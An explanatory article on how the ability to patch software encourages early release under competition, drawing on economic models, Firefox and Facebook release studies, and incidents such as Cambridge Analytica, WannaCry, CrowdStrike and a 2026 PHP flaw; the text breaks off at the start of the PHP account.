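# Software patching and the cost of shipping unsafe products under competition

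## Why the ability to patch invites early release

Software patching is the repair of a program after people have begun to use it. A maker writes one corrected file, and a fault missed in testing disappears from every copy that receives it. Makers of phones, cars and AI services all keep changing their software after sale. The ability to patch also affects when a firm chooses to release a product. Economists and software engineers have studied this effect since the early 2000s, mostly with mathematical models of a firm choosing its launch date.

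When a firm's product works but still contains faults, and a rival is about to launch, the firm can test for another three months or ship now and repair the faults later. More testing means three more months of salaries, lost sales, and perhaps customers lost to the rival. If the firm ships now, it bears only its share of the damage the faults do before they are repaired. The case for more testing would be strong if faults could not be repaired after sale, but cheap repairs weaken it. Purdue University's *Market failure of secure software*, a set of lecture slides, lists the vendor's reasons for shipping early: the first product often becomes the standard, patches cost little, no expensive recall follows, and users can do the testing.

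A patch is a change to software already in use that repairs a fault. An over-the-air update is a patch that the manufacturer sends to a device wirelessly, without a workshop visit. A rollback replaces a faulty version of the software with an earlier one. A recall is a legal procedure in which the manufacturer declares a safety defect and repairs every affected product free of charge. That repair may be a download, so the same event can be both a recall and an over-the-air update. A recall's completion rate is the share of recalled products that have received the repair.

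Exposure time is the number of days users stay at risk from a fault, which is the total time taken to notice the fault, write the fix and have users install it. External harm is harm to people who neither made nor bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car. Irreversible harm is harm that no later change to the product can undo, such as a death or a leak of personal data. Harm can be both external and irreversible, as when the pedestrian dies.

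### A repair with a fixed cost

The best-known economic model of the decision is in *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006). In the model, a firm chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. If it releases later, the product has fewer bugs at launch, but customers wait longer to use it. The release date and the investment in fixes both affect how much the firm sells.

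An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, and Arora and colleagues point out that the same holds for repairs. The firm pays programmers to find the fault and write the correction, but after that, correcting a million copies costs hardly more than correcting one. A patch therefore has a fixed cost, and the more copies the firm has sold, the lower that cost is per copy.

The larger the market, the stronger the incentive to release software early with more bugs and patch it later. Suppose a patch costs $1 million to write and nothing to distribute, and launching three months early brings in an extra $2 per customer. With 10,000 customers, the early launch earns an extra $20,000, far less than the cost of the patch. With 10 million customers, it earns an extra $20 million, and the patch costs ten cents a copy. If a maker of physical goods gained the same $2 per unit but each repair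 took $100 of labour, it would lose $98 on every unit it had to repair, whether it sold 10,000 or 10 million.

In the model of Arora and colleagues, market size affects the choice of quality for software but not for physical goods. They also compare two monopolists with similar costs, one selling software and the other a physical product. The software monopolist releases its product with more bugs and invests more in support afterwards.

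More surprisingly, they find that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than is socially optimal, meaning best for the firm and its customers taken together. The reason again seems to be market size. A monopolist keeps its price high and so sells fewer copies than would be best for society, which leaves it fewer over which to spread the cost of a patch. Selling first and fixing later is therefore less profitable for a monopolist than it would be for a seller that served the whole market.

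An earlier working paper under the same title, by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), also finds that investment in patching and early entry reinforce each other: a firm that has spent more on its capacity to patch can enter the market sooner. In a duopoly, a market with two sellers, the firm whose product offers customers more value always enters earlier than a monopolist would, launches with more bugs, and patches more. Arora and colleagues call this ironic because the better firm starts with the worse product. Its customers are still better off, because they get the product sooner and receive better support.

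So some early release is good for customers, and a critic of fast shipping has to grant it. A person who gets a useful program three months sooner and loses two afternoons to crashes may well be glad of the bargain. Since the lone monopolist was too slow to begin with, a rival who forces the pace does not necessarily make things worse in this model. (Whether rivalry also makes vendors patch faster is a matter for measurement, which Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, attempted with flaws that several vendors shared.)

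The scope of the result depends on the kind of harm a bug causes. The abstract of *Sell First, Fix Later* discusses bugs, release dates and the cost of patches, but not external or irreversible harm. Its conclusion that a monopolist releases software too late fits a word processor, where bugs annoy the people who chose to buy it and a patch ends the annoyance. The same conclusion should not be applied to a car's braking software, where a bug can kill someone who never bought the car and a later patch cannot undo the death.

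### Users as testers

Early release saves a firm money because repair is cheap and because users find bugs without being paid. Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, compare the costs for a company that can issue patches. Testing costs a fixed amount per day, and each bug a customer finds costs a fixed amount in repair and lost reputation and business. Late release costs more the longer the delay. To minimise the total, the company keeps testing after release, so its testers and customers look for bugs at the same time. Roy and Bagchi leave out the cost of distributing patches because they consider it low. The best release date is later when a bug found by a customer costs more relative to a day of testing, so they do not conclude that the company should ship as soon as its programmers finish.

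Testing that continues after launch could even leave users better off. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a study of programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws, cites a 2012 model by Jiang and colleagues in which a firm that keeps testing after launch releases its software earlier and with more bugs. The number of bugs then falls faster, and the software fails less often over its lifetime. This is probably the best argument for shipping early, but it depends on the firm continuing to test once the software is earning money.

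August and Niculescu (2013) give the fullest account of users as testers, in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*. They had in mind the reports that programs automatically send to their makers after a crash. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million of these a day by 2010, and Microsoft's chief executive told customers in 2002 that such reports had let the company deal with 29 per cent of the errors involving Windows XP in a single service pack. The saving can be large, because correcting bugs can account for 50 to 75 per cent of the cost of developing software.

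In their model the firm finds bugs at a rate proportional to the number still hidden:

new bugs found per day = d × (all bugs − bugs already found)

Before release, d depends on the firm's own testing, which it pays for. The firm stops testing at release, and d then equals the number of users, times the share who agree to send reports, times what each reporting user contributes. A popular product can soon have a higher d than any test department could achieve.

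The formula has an implication for safety that August and Niculescu do not discuss. Twice as many users will find a given bug in about half the time, but twice as many people are using the faulty product each day. If every user runs the same risk, the number harmed before anyone notices the bug is roughly the same in a large market as in a small one. But a larger market does mean more harm after the bug is found, while the firm writes the fix and users get round to installing it.

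A firm whose users report more bugs often releases earlier, but not always. August and Niculescu give the firm four costs: testing, processing reports, fixing bugs, and the goodwill it loses when bad software makes users unhappy. When goodwill matters a great deal and reports are cheap to process, more reporting leads to earlier release, because users help the firm remove the bugs that annoy them. When reports are expensive to process and users find few bugs compared with the firm's own testers, the firm does better to wait and ship a product with fewer bugs. A short product life also favours early release, at least while each user finds few bugs. With little time left to sell, the firm may do best to launch as soon as anyone will take the product.

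Fast repair is part of what makes an early release profitable. If the firm fixes bugs too slowly, it has reason to delay release, because users' complaints would pile up and it could not deal with them. In a preliminary calculation with bugs of differing severity, the firm released later as the share of severe bugs rose. A firm that counts only its own costs will therefore still delay a product if its faults would hurt customers badly enough to raise those costs.

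August and Niculescu see Apple's iOS 5, the 2011 version of its phone software, as support for their reasoning. It came out soon after its predecessor, with flaws that drained the battery. Apple had careful engineering, many users eager to try the new features and much goodwill at stake, which are conditions under which the model favours an early launch. The example fits the model but hardly tests it. The model also assumes that fixes introduce no new bugs, and it leaves out competition, which August and Niculescu defer to later work.

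Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, compared a vendor that hosts its program for customers to use over the internet with one whose customers run the program on their own machines. In a result they call surprising, the hosting vendor maximizes its profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them, and it earns more than the other vendor. It does so even though it bears a larger share of the cost of defects, which might be expected to make it more cautious.

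They find that the hosting vendor leaves more defects after patching than the traditional vendor does, but may still leave fewer than would be socially efficient, so hosted software is not necessarily too buggy. The result does count against the assumption that a firm will test for longer when it bears more of the damage. This is somewhat relevant to AI because many AI products are hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, so the provider can change or withdraw them for everyone at once.

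### Exposure time in numbers

These models measure profit. To see what early release does to the people at risk, a simpler sum will do:

people harmed = number of defects × people harmed per day by each defect × exposure time in days

In an invented example, a defect harms 2 people a day. The firm takes 30 days to notice it and 5 to write the fix, and users take 10 to install it. Exposure time is therefore 45 days, and the defect harms 90 people. If the repair needs a workshop visit, installation takes 300 days instead of 10.

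| Invented case | Defects | Exposure time per defect | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair by download | 1 | 30 + 5 + 10 = 45 days | 90 |
| Repair by workshop recall | 1 | 30 + 5 + 300 = 335 days | 670 |
| Repair by download, earlier release | 8 | 45 days | 720 |

For a single defect, the download spares 580 people. The last row includes the firm's response. Because the firm knows it can repair the product by download, it tests less and ships eight such defects instead of one. These harm 720 people, more than the 670 harmed by one defect under the old arrangement. Seven defects would have harmed 630, slightly fewer than under the old arrangement.

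Most of the 45 days pass before the firm notices the fault, and faster downloads don't shorten that time. Even if every user installed the fix the moment it was ready, one defect would still harm 70 people. If the firm instead kept its testers at work after launch, as in the model by Jiang and colleagues, and noticed each defect within 5 days, exposure time would fall to 20 days. The eight defects would then harm 320 people in total, less than half the number harmed by the single defect under the workshop recall. Whether the ability to patch makes people safer overall therefore depends on how many more defects the firm lets through and how hard it looks for them afterwards.

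The calculation is crude in at least two ways. Not all users install a fix on the tenth day, and those who never install it stay exposed. The calculation also counts every harm equally. A firm can apologise and refund users who lose an hour's work, but if the harm is death, the patch only prevents further deaths and does nothing for the 90 people already killed.

### The firm's own cost and the total cost

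A firm choosing a launch date weighs its own costs, which are the work of fixing the bug, refunds, lost customers and any payments a court orders. Roy and Bagchi's cost per bug and August and Niculescu's goodwill cost are both costs to the firm. The firm has no particular reason to count all the harm the bug does, which includes harm to people who aren't its customers. If a car injures a pedestrian, for example, the carmaker bears a cost only if the victim sues, a regulator steps in or the news puts buyers off.

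Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, treat the two costs separately and add a rival firm. In their model, a firm has an AI product that may be unsafe, and there are two periods. The firm can launch in the first period, which reveals whether the product is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it before the second period. Alternatively, the firm can spend the first period testing and launch in the second if the test finds no problem. A safe product earns the firm 1 in each period and gives consumers an additional benefit, C. An unsafe product does damage D to society, of which the firm pays only its liability, L.

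A made-up example shows how much the option to withdraw a product matters. Let the product be unsafe with probability 0.3, let L be 3, and let the second period count as much as the first. A firm with no rival that launches at once can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. If it could not withdraw an unsafe product and bore the loss in both periods, it could expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, and it would not launch untested. A developer that publishes open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives up the option to withdraw because anyone can download and run a copy.

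The firm can instead wait and test the product before launch, and the value of doing so depends on how good the test is. If the test catches half of all unsafe products, waiting is worth 0.25, so the firm launches at once. With a perfect test, waiting is worth 0.7, and the firm waits.

Suppose the firm now has a rival. Both firms have a perfect test, and their products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. If they launch at the same time, they split the market. If one launches first with a safe product, it keeps 90 per cent of the market after the other arrives. With these figures, the payoff rules of Choi and colleagues give one firm the following expected profits.

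| | Rival launches now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm launches now | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Firm tests first | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more by launching now. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both launch untested and earn 0.25 each. They would have earned 0.35 each if both had tested, and either firm would have tested if it were alone in the market. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It becomes more likely as the advantage of going first grows. At least with these figures, the race also depends on the option to withdraw a product. If the firms could not pull an unsafe product, the payoffs in the top row would be −0.2 and −0.47, and both firms would test.

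Competition can also delay release. When products are alike and tests are poor, a firm can learn a lot from its competitor's launch, so both may wait in the hope that the other will go first. Choi and colleagues find that this can leave too few firms in the market, a distortion in the opposite direction.

The gap between L and D leads to a simple rule for a firm without rivals. From society's point of view, the firm launches too readily when D/L is greater than 1 + C and too cautiously when it is smaller. The first case arises when the damage the firm escapes paying for, relative to the damage it pays for, exceeds the benefit it fails to collect from consumers, relative to the benefit it collects. The rule helps put in context the finding by Arora and colleagues that a monopolist ships too late. That may well be true when bugs hurt hardly anyone except buyers and the buyers gain a lot from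 having the product early. Once harm to outsiders is large enough, the monopolist ships too early. In the example with L at 3, if C is 1 and D is 12, an immediate launch is still worth 0.5 to the firm but −0.8 to society as a whole.

Liability rules determine L, and a legislator who knew all the numbers could set it so that a single firm would make the choice that is best for society. Under competition, even that liability can fail. If D is 6 instead of 12, a liability of 3 is exactly right for a firm with no rival. But the table is also based on a liability of 3, and there both firms launch untested, so society gets 1.0 instead of the 1.4 it would have had if both had tested first.

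## Rapid release at Firefox and Facebook

Releasing first and repairing later probably works best for browsers and social apps. Most of their faults waste a few minutes of a user's time, the person who suffers is usually the one who chose the program, and the maker can send a correction over the internet connection that the product needs anyway. The makers also compete for users who can switch to a rival in an afternoon. There are unusually full records of what happened as the makers of Firefox and Facebook released faster.

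Mozilla used to spend 12 to 18 months on each major version of Firefox. In March 2011 it moved to a six-week schedule, and Firefox 5, the first version on that schedule, came out that June. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) attributes the change partly to competition from Google's Chrome, which already had a fast release schedule and was taking users from Firefox.

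### How rapid release works

Firefox released a new version every six weeks, but a change took about 18 weeks to reach everyone because each version first spent six weeks in each of three test editions, called nightly, aurora and beta. A 2011 estimate put the number of users at about 100,000 for nightly, a million for aurora, ten million for beta and more than 100 million for the finished browser. One of Mozilla's quality engineers later gave much lower figures for nightly (25,000) and beta (1.2 million). If a feature wasn't ready, developers switched it off and left it for a later version.

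Mozilla receives automatic crash reports from all four editions of Firefox. Each report includes the piece of code that failed, the operating system and the plug-ins in use. A server groups similar reports, Mozilla's staff rank the groups by frequency, and testers open bug reports for the most common crashes.

A company that runs its program on its own servers can release even faster. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* describes a system that the company finished introducing in April 2017. New code that passes automated tests goes first to Facebook's employees, then to 2 per cent of the live site, and then to everyone, all within a few hours. Engineers watch for alerts at each stage and can stop the release. They also ship many new features switched off and control them through a system called Gatekeeper. If a feature causes problems after they turn it on, they can turn it off without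 rolling back the whole site.

The 2 per cent stage reduces the harm a fault does after the company notices it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a fault hits one user in a thousand every hour, the company notices it after 1,000 reports, and withdrawing the update takes an hour. If a billion people receive the update at once, the company notices within four seconds, but another million people run into the fault before the update is withdrawn. If only 2 per cent of them receive it, the company takes three minutes to notice, and about 20,000 more people run into the fault. About 1,000 people are affected before the company notices in either case, but the staged rollout cuts the number affected afterwards by a factor of 50.

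Releasing an update to 2 per cent of users first can still miss rare faults. If a fault hit one user in ten million every hour, that group would produce two reports an hour, and the update might go to everyone before an engineer saw a pattern. A fault that leaks data without crashing anything may produce no reports.

Phone apps are harder to update than websites because companies can release new versions only periodically and users choose when to upgrade (Rossi, Shibley and colleagues, 2016). Even so, by 2017 Facebook had cut the interval between releases of its phone apps from four weeks to one, and was sending daily test versions to about a million Android users.

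### Firefox before and after the switch

The switch let researchers compare the same browser on two schedules. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) examined the versions that Mozilla released in 2010 and 2011. These were Firefox 3.6 and 4 from the old schedule and Firefox 5 to 9 from the new one, along with their minor updates. The 2014 study extended this work with comments from two Mozilla engineers and an analysis of the code's history.

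Both studies used crash reports and the bugs that Mozilla's staff had linked to them. A version that people use for a year collects more bug reports than one they use for six weeks, so the researchers divided the number of bugs by the number of days until the next version.

| Measure | Old schedule | Six-week schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported after release, per day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
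| Crashes per day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Median time to fix a bug found after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of those bugs fixed | At least half, in almost every version | Under half, in every version |

It is hard to tell whether the shorter running time reflects badly on the new schedule, because it covers only sessions that ended in a crash. It measures how soon crashes came, not how often. One of the Mozilla engineers thought the drop came around the time of Firefox 4, from changes to the browser unrelated to the schedule. Firefox 4 was the last version on the old schedule, so if he is right, the drop began before the six-week releases did. The other engineer suspected the cause was the way Mozilla now worked, with about 30 branches of the code in development at once. Each branch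 could pass its own tests and still cause trouble when developers merged it with the rest.

The six-day repair time probably makes repairs under the new schedule look faster than they were. Khomh and colleagues could time only fixed bugs, and developers left more bugs unfixed under the new schedule. One engineer explained that some defects are trivial while others take weeks of careful inspection. When a version took a year, developers had time for both kinds, but now "the harder ones get pushed out to later releases". The typical bug fixed under the new schedule may therefore have been easier to fix. The crash data also ended when Firefox 5 was only six months old, which left little time for slow repairs to appear in the figures.

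A fix helps users only once it reaches them. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay*, a later study by da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, followed 72,114 bug reports and feature requests for Firefox 1.0 to 27 from first report to release. Under rapid release, developers took a median of 6 days to write a fix, down from 9. The finished fix then took a median of 104 days to reach users, up from 54. The total time from report to release hardly changed.

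The old schedule was quicker than it looked because Mozilla had issued minor versions between the major ones. Fixes in these minor versions reached users in a median of 25 days. Including minor versions, Mozilla released something every 40 days under the old schedule and every 42 days under the new one. However, the new schedule made the total time much more predictable, and it was faster than the old major versions alone.

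So rapid release shortened the part of exposure time spent writing the fix, but on average lengthened the wait for its release. That average includes new features as well as bug fixes, however, and waiting for a feature doesn't put users at risk. Mozilla could still release urgent fixes between scheduled versions, and da Costa and colleagues found no significant difference between the two schedules in how long those fixes took to be released once written.

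Users installed new versions sooner after Firefox switched to rapid releases. Khomh and colleagues counted the weeks until an outdated version accounted for less than half of all crash reports. This took seven to nine weeks for the last versions on the old schedule and three to five weeks for Firefox 6, 7 and 8. But almost 20 per cent of users stayed on an old version for a very long time. Many of these were companies, which could not check a new browser against their own systems every six weeks. Mozilla eventually offered them a slower edition, which it supported for 54 weeks at a time.

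### Fewer testers and a narrower range of tests

The economic models of early release predict that a firm will let its users do some of the testing. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, provides the best evidence on whether this happened at Firefox. They analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 tests from 2006 to 2012. Most of the tests were manual. For example, a volunteer might visit two websites, press the back button twice and the forward button twice, and record whether the browser behaved as expected.

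Under rapid release, testers ran more tests a day, a median of 127 compared with 51, but they repeated a smaller set of tests. They used almost 1,100 different tests on Firefox 4, 270 on Firefox 5, and only about 100 on Firefox 12. The number of testers fell even further, from 6,010 for versions on the old schedule to 105 for versions on the new one. Mozilla made up for some of the loss by nearly doubling its team of contract testers.

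A Mozilla engineer told the researchers that the narrower range of testing was a strength, because testers could look deeply into the few areas most likely to fail. He saw the loss of volunteers as a weakness, because the remaining testers no longer resembled the general public and Mozilla often heard about problems only after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers". He did not suggest that Mozilla planned this. Some testing moved to after release because six weeks left no time to build a large group of volunteers.

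The recorded fall in testing overstates the real loss, because Mozilla automated many tests around the time of the switch and these disappeared from the records. When Mäntylä and colleagues controlled for the shorter intervals between releases and the passage of time, the rise in daily test runs disappeared, but the falls in the number of testers and of different tests remained.

If testers check less, some fixes may turn out not to work. In *Do Rapid Releases Affect Bug Reopening?*, Souza, Chavez and Bittencourt (2014) measured the share of bugs marked as fixed that developers later had to reopen. It rose from 12.6 per cent to 13.5 per cent after the switch to rapid releases. The increase of about 7 per cent given in their abstract is relative; the absolute increase is less than one percentage point.

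Even that small rise is doubtful. Before 2011, Mozilla's developers marked a bug as fixed and reopened it if the fix failed an automated test. From 2011 they marked it as fixed only after the fix passed, and withdrew the code if it failed. So what counted as a reopened bug changed in the same year as the release schedule. Souza and colleagues report that they tried to answer their question three times, each time knowing more about Mozilla's process, and got contradictory results.

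### What one browser cannot show

Mozilla changed Firefox's schedule only once, and it changed much else at about the same time, so a before-and-after study cannot isolate the schedule's effect. One engineer called the period around Firefox 4 a crisis. Mozilla was also running projects to reduce memory use and crashes, and had begun work on an operating system for phones. The average number of developers working on Firefox each month rose from 145 to 227.

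There was no control version of Firefox that stayed on the old schedule, and Chrome is a poor substitute because it had released quickly from the start. An earlier study by Baysal and colleagues compared the two browsers and found that Firefox, then still on its slow schedule, fixed bugs a median of 16 days sooner than Chrome, although the difference could have been chance. Khomh and colleagues found the opposite within Firefox.

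Crash reports also miss many problems, such as a security hole that an attacker uses quietly or a setting that reveals more than the user intended. And a finding of no significant difference, based on a few dozen versions, doesn't rule out a modest one. The Firefox record is good evidence that rapid release doesn't have to make a program crash constantly, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't harm users.

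### Facebook's deployment record

Facebook went further than Mozilla by adopting continuous deployment, in which developers release each small change as soon as they have tested it. Savor, Douglas and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA*, analysed the practice at Facebook from 2008 to 2014 and at OANDA, a currency-trading firm. Several of them worked at Facebook or OANDA. Neither company had a separate testing team. Developers tested their own code, decided when to release it and took turns on call to deal with failures. The average Facebook developer released 3.5 updates a week, and half of all updates changed 33 lines of code or fewer.

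Over those years the number of developers grew 20-fold and the amount of code 50-fold. Facebook's staff recorded more than 4,750 failures and graded each one as critical, medium or low priority. Savor and colleagues plotted the number of failures in each month against the number of deployments. Their trend lines show about 4 more critical failures, 13 more of medium priority and 61 more of low priority for every 10,000 additional deployments in a month. Critical failures rose so little that Savor and colleagues call their number almost constant.

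One likely reason is that a small change is easier to check and undo. OANDA's experience offers a rough comparison. The company also supplied its trading software to several large banks that did not allow continuous updates, and each update for them bundled thousands of changes. When an update failed, engineers struggled to find the cause, and by then the developers had moved on to much later versions. Noncritical bugs that irritated the banks' customers went unfixed for months.

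The Facebook figures come from insiders, and employees decided what to record as a failure and how serious it was. The harm from critical failures may have grown even though their number held steady, because Facebook had far more users in 2014 than in 2008 and a failure of the whole site affected more of them. Maintaining quality also took work. When developers' output surged between early 2009 and mid-2010, the number of emergency fixes rose, and the company gave up some speed to bring it down. About 5 per cent of Facebook's engineers worked on the tools that made continuous deployment possible, compared with 15 per cent at OANDA, a much smaller firm.

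After several years of successful continuous deployment, OANDA also lost a significant amount of money within seconds because of a faulty release, and no rollback could reverse the loss. Engineers can withdraw a bad update in minutes, which is fast enough for a broken web page but far too slow for a trading system. An automated test had caught the bug before the release, but staff ignored the warning because the tests produced so many false alarms.

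On 30 April 2014, at Facebook's developer conference, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg replaced the company's motto "Move fast and break things" with "Move fast with stable infra" (short for infrastructure). He explained that having to go back and fix bugs had been slowing the company down. His argument was more about speed than harm to users, but it shows that repairs after release had become a burden even for a company that could change its website several times a day.

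Meta's *Scaling Releases* reports that moving to continuous releases took the website from three releases a day to ten, and that the pace in 2024 was similar.

AI coding tools have since let teams release more new code. DORA, a research group at Google that surveys software workers, reported in 2024 that a 25 per cent increase in a team's use of AI was associated with an estimated 7.2 per cent fall in the stability of its releases. Its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, linked greater use of AI to faster delivery but still to more instability. These are correlations in survey answers, so they cannot establish that AI-written code caused the instability. They do suggest that failures at Facebook stayed almost constant because testing and monitoring grew along with the code, which may not happen in a team that merely writes code faster.

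### Friends' data that Facebook could not call back

At the same conference in April 2014, Facebook announced that it would restrict outside developers' access to information about users' friends. Until then, someone who installed a developer's app on Facebook could give it access to information about their friends as well as themselves. The friends had not installed the app and usually did not know about it. Facebook had deliberately offered this access as one way to attract developers to its platform. Because the feature worked as intended, a staged rollout would not have caught the problem, and a record of software failures would have no obvious place for it.

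Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had built a personality quiz that used this access. Zuckerberg later said that about 300,000 people had installed it. Facebook estimated in April 2018 that through them the app had collected information on as many as 87 million people, or about 290 per installation. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on American election campaigns. Nearly all the people whose information was collected had never used the quiz, so the harm to them was an externality.

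The change Facebook announced in 2014 stopped new apps from collecting data on users' friends who had not installed them. Existing apps kept their access for another year, until 30 April 2015, to give developers time to adapt. Kogan's company signed its contract with SCL, the group to which Cambridge Analytica belonged, in June 2014, after the announcement but well before the deadline. Facebook ran the servers that supplied the data, so it could have cut off every app on the day of the announcement. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that some developers kept access to friends' data until June 2018.

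Closing the access stopped further collection but did not affect data that had already left Facebook's servers. In December 2015 *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica was using data from Facebook users. Facebook banned Kogan's app and demanded that he and the consultancy delete the data. Both certified that they had, but in March 2018 *The New York Times* and *The Observer* reported that copies still existed. Facebook could have corrected a fault in its own software on every server within hours, but it could only ask others to delete the data and rely on their answer. Even a thorough search of one company's computers could not have proved that no other copy existed.

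The penalties came later still, beginning in October 2018, when Britain's Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000, the most that the law then in force allowed. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty for this and other privacy failures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission settled for another $100 million because Facebook had told investors that misuse of data was only a possibility when it already knew of a case. In December 2022 the company agreed to pay $725 million to settle a lawsuit by users. The first of these penalties came more than four years after Facebook decided to give existing apps another year, so the prospect of paying probably had little influence on that decision.

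## Security updates that arrive late, go uninstalled or cause failures

Facebook could correct its website within hours because it ran the servers. Most software runs on machines the vendor doesn't own, and a patch doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs it. Delay is especially dangerous when the fault is a security flaw, because attackers can compare the corrected program with the old one to find the flaw, then exploit it on machines without the patch. Some vendors shorten the delay by installing updates automatically, but a bad update can then reach every machine before anyone can stop it.

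### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft published a patch for a critical flaw in Windows. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released attack software, taken from the US National Security Agency, that used the same flaw. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a program called WannaCry began spreading between unpatched computers, locking their files and demanding a ransom. It struck more than 200,000 machines in over 150 countries and cost billions of dollars in lost work, repairs, ransoms and lost files, according to figures cited in *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018).

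The worst known damage was in England's National Health Service. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending in Britain, found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, for which a free patch was available, and the health service's technology agency had told trusts in March and April to install it. Windows XP users had no free patch until the attack had begun, because Microsoft had stopped supporting that version in 2014. Patients had no say in these decisions, so their missed treatment was an external harm.

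Some computers were still unpatched after WannaCry. In late June a second program, NotPetya, spread through the same flaw, and the shipping company Maersk lost $200 million to $300 million when it had to halt work at 76 port terminals. NotPetya could also move from an unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network, so some owners who had installed the patch were hit because a colleague had not.

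### Why owners leave patches uninstalled

August and colleagues argue that owners who don't patch are often making a reasonable choice for themselves. A company has to test a patch against its own systems, install it on working servers and test again, at a cost that studies put at about $1,000 per server. Home users mostly dislike the interruption. In their model, an owner who skips the patch faces this expected loss from an attack that spreads between machines:

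expected loss = chance that an attack appears × share of machines unpatched × loss if hit

Suppose the chance of an attack is 10 per cent and 60 per cent of machines lack the patch. An owner who would lose $10,000 from a break-in expects to lose $600, less than the $1,000 cost of patching, and does nothing. An owner with $50,000 at stake expects to lose $3,000 and patches. As owners like the second one install the patch, the unpatched share falls, perhaps to 30 per cent, and the first owner's expected loss drops to $300. He now has even less reason to act. He also ignores the risk that his machine adds to everyone else's, much as a person who skips a vaccination does. (The full model adds a second risk, from targeted attacks, which doesn't depend on how many others have patched.)

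One proposed remedy is to charge users for the right to refuse updates and give a discount to those who let the vendor install them immediately. In the model behind this proposal, the policy greatly reduces the number of unpatched machines and raises the vendor's profit. It doesn't always make society better off, because when automatic patching costs users little, the vendor may set prices that drive some of them away from the product.

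August and colleagues recognise that an automatic patch can crash a machine, and they count this as a cost to the user who accepts it. They mention QuadrigaCX, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost $14 million because it had not properly tested an update. A cost per user is a reasonable way to model scattered failures, but it works less well when one update breaks millions of machines in the same hour, as happened in 2024.

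### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon that detects attacks on company computers. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where a serious error crashes the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small file of new detection rules. Windows computers that received the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft later estimated that 8.5 million machines had failed. These were less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

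The file added detection rules rather than repairing a fault, so it was not strictly a patch, but it was delivered automatically, as a patch would be. CrowdStrike withdrew it quickly, which helped mainly the machines that had not yet received it. Most of the others could not stay running long enough to download the corrected version, so staff had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding a separate recovery key for an encrypted disk. On 25 July, six days after the file's release, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that 97 per cent of its Windows installations were working again.

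The work needed for this repair rose with the number of machines, as it does with physical goods. If each repair took 15 minutes, which is probably low for a computer in a locked cabinet at an airport, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. CrowdStrike's customers did most of this work. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, a firm that models the cost of cloud failures, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

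CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published in August 2024, traces the crash to a new type of rule that had 21 fields, when the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type had accepted anything in the last field, so the missing value had never mattered. One of the rules sent on 19 July did check that field, and Falcon tried to read a value that wasn't there. The company's tests had also allowed any value in the last field, so they missed the fault. A separate program that checked new rules before release was written on the assumption that all 21 values would be present, and it passed the file.

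CrowdStrike also skipped two safeguards that mattered more, because either would probably have caught the fault whatever its cause. It did not run the new rules on a working copy of Falcon before releasing them, and it sent them to all customers at once. The company did release new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, but neither protection applied to detection rules. CrowdStrike treated rules differently because it wanted to respond quickly to new attack methods. Security firms compete partly on that speed, although the analysis does not attribute the failure to competition. A staged rollout would have delayed the protection by some hours, but a fault that crashes machines on arrival would have been obvious in the first small group. The company has since added staging and let customers decide when to receive new rules.

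### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its developers issued emergency patches for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server. A developer had noticed the first signs of one of them two years earlier. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, explains the delay in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team drew up several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions written by outsiders. The team made decisions by consensus, feared choosing wrongly and knew of no practical attack, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls this "a structural failure".

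On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on a server. Fixing it then became the foundation's first priority. The plan was to give large web hosts the patch in advance and publish it for everyone on 22 October, but word got out before then. The times below come from the foundation and from three accounts of the week: Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026), InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) and CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026).

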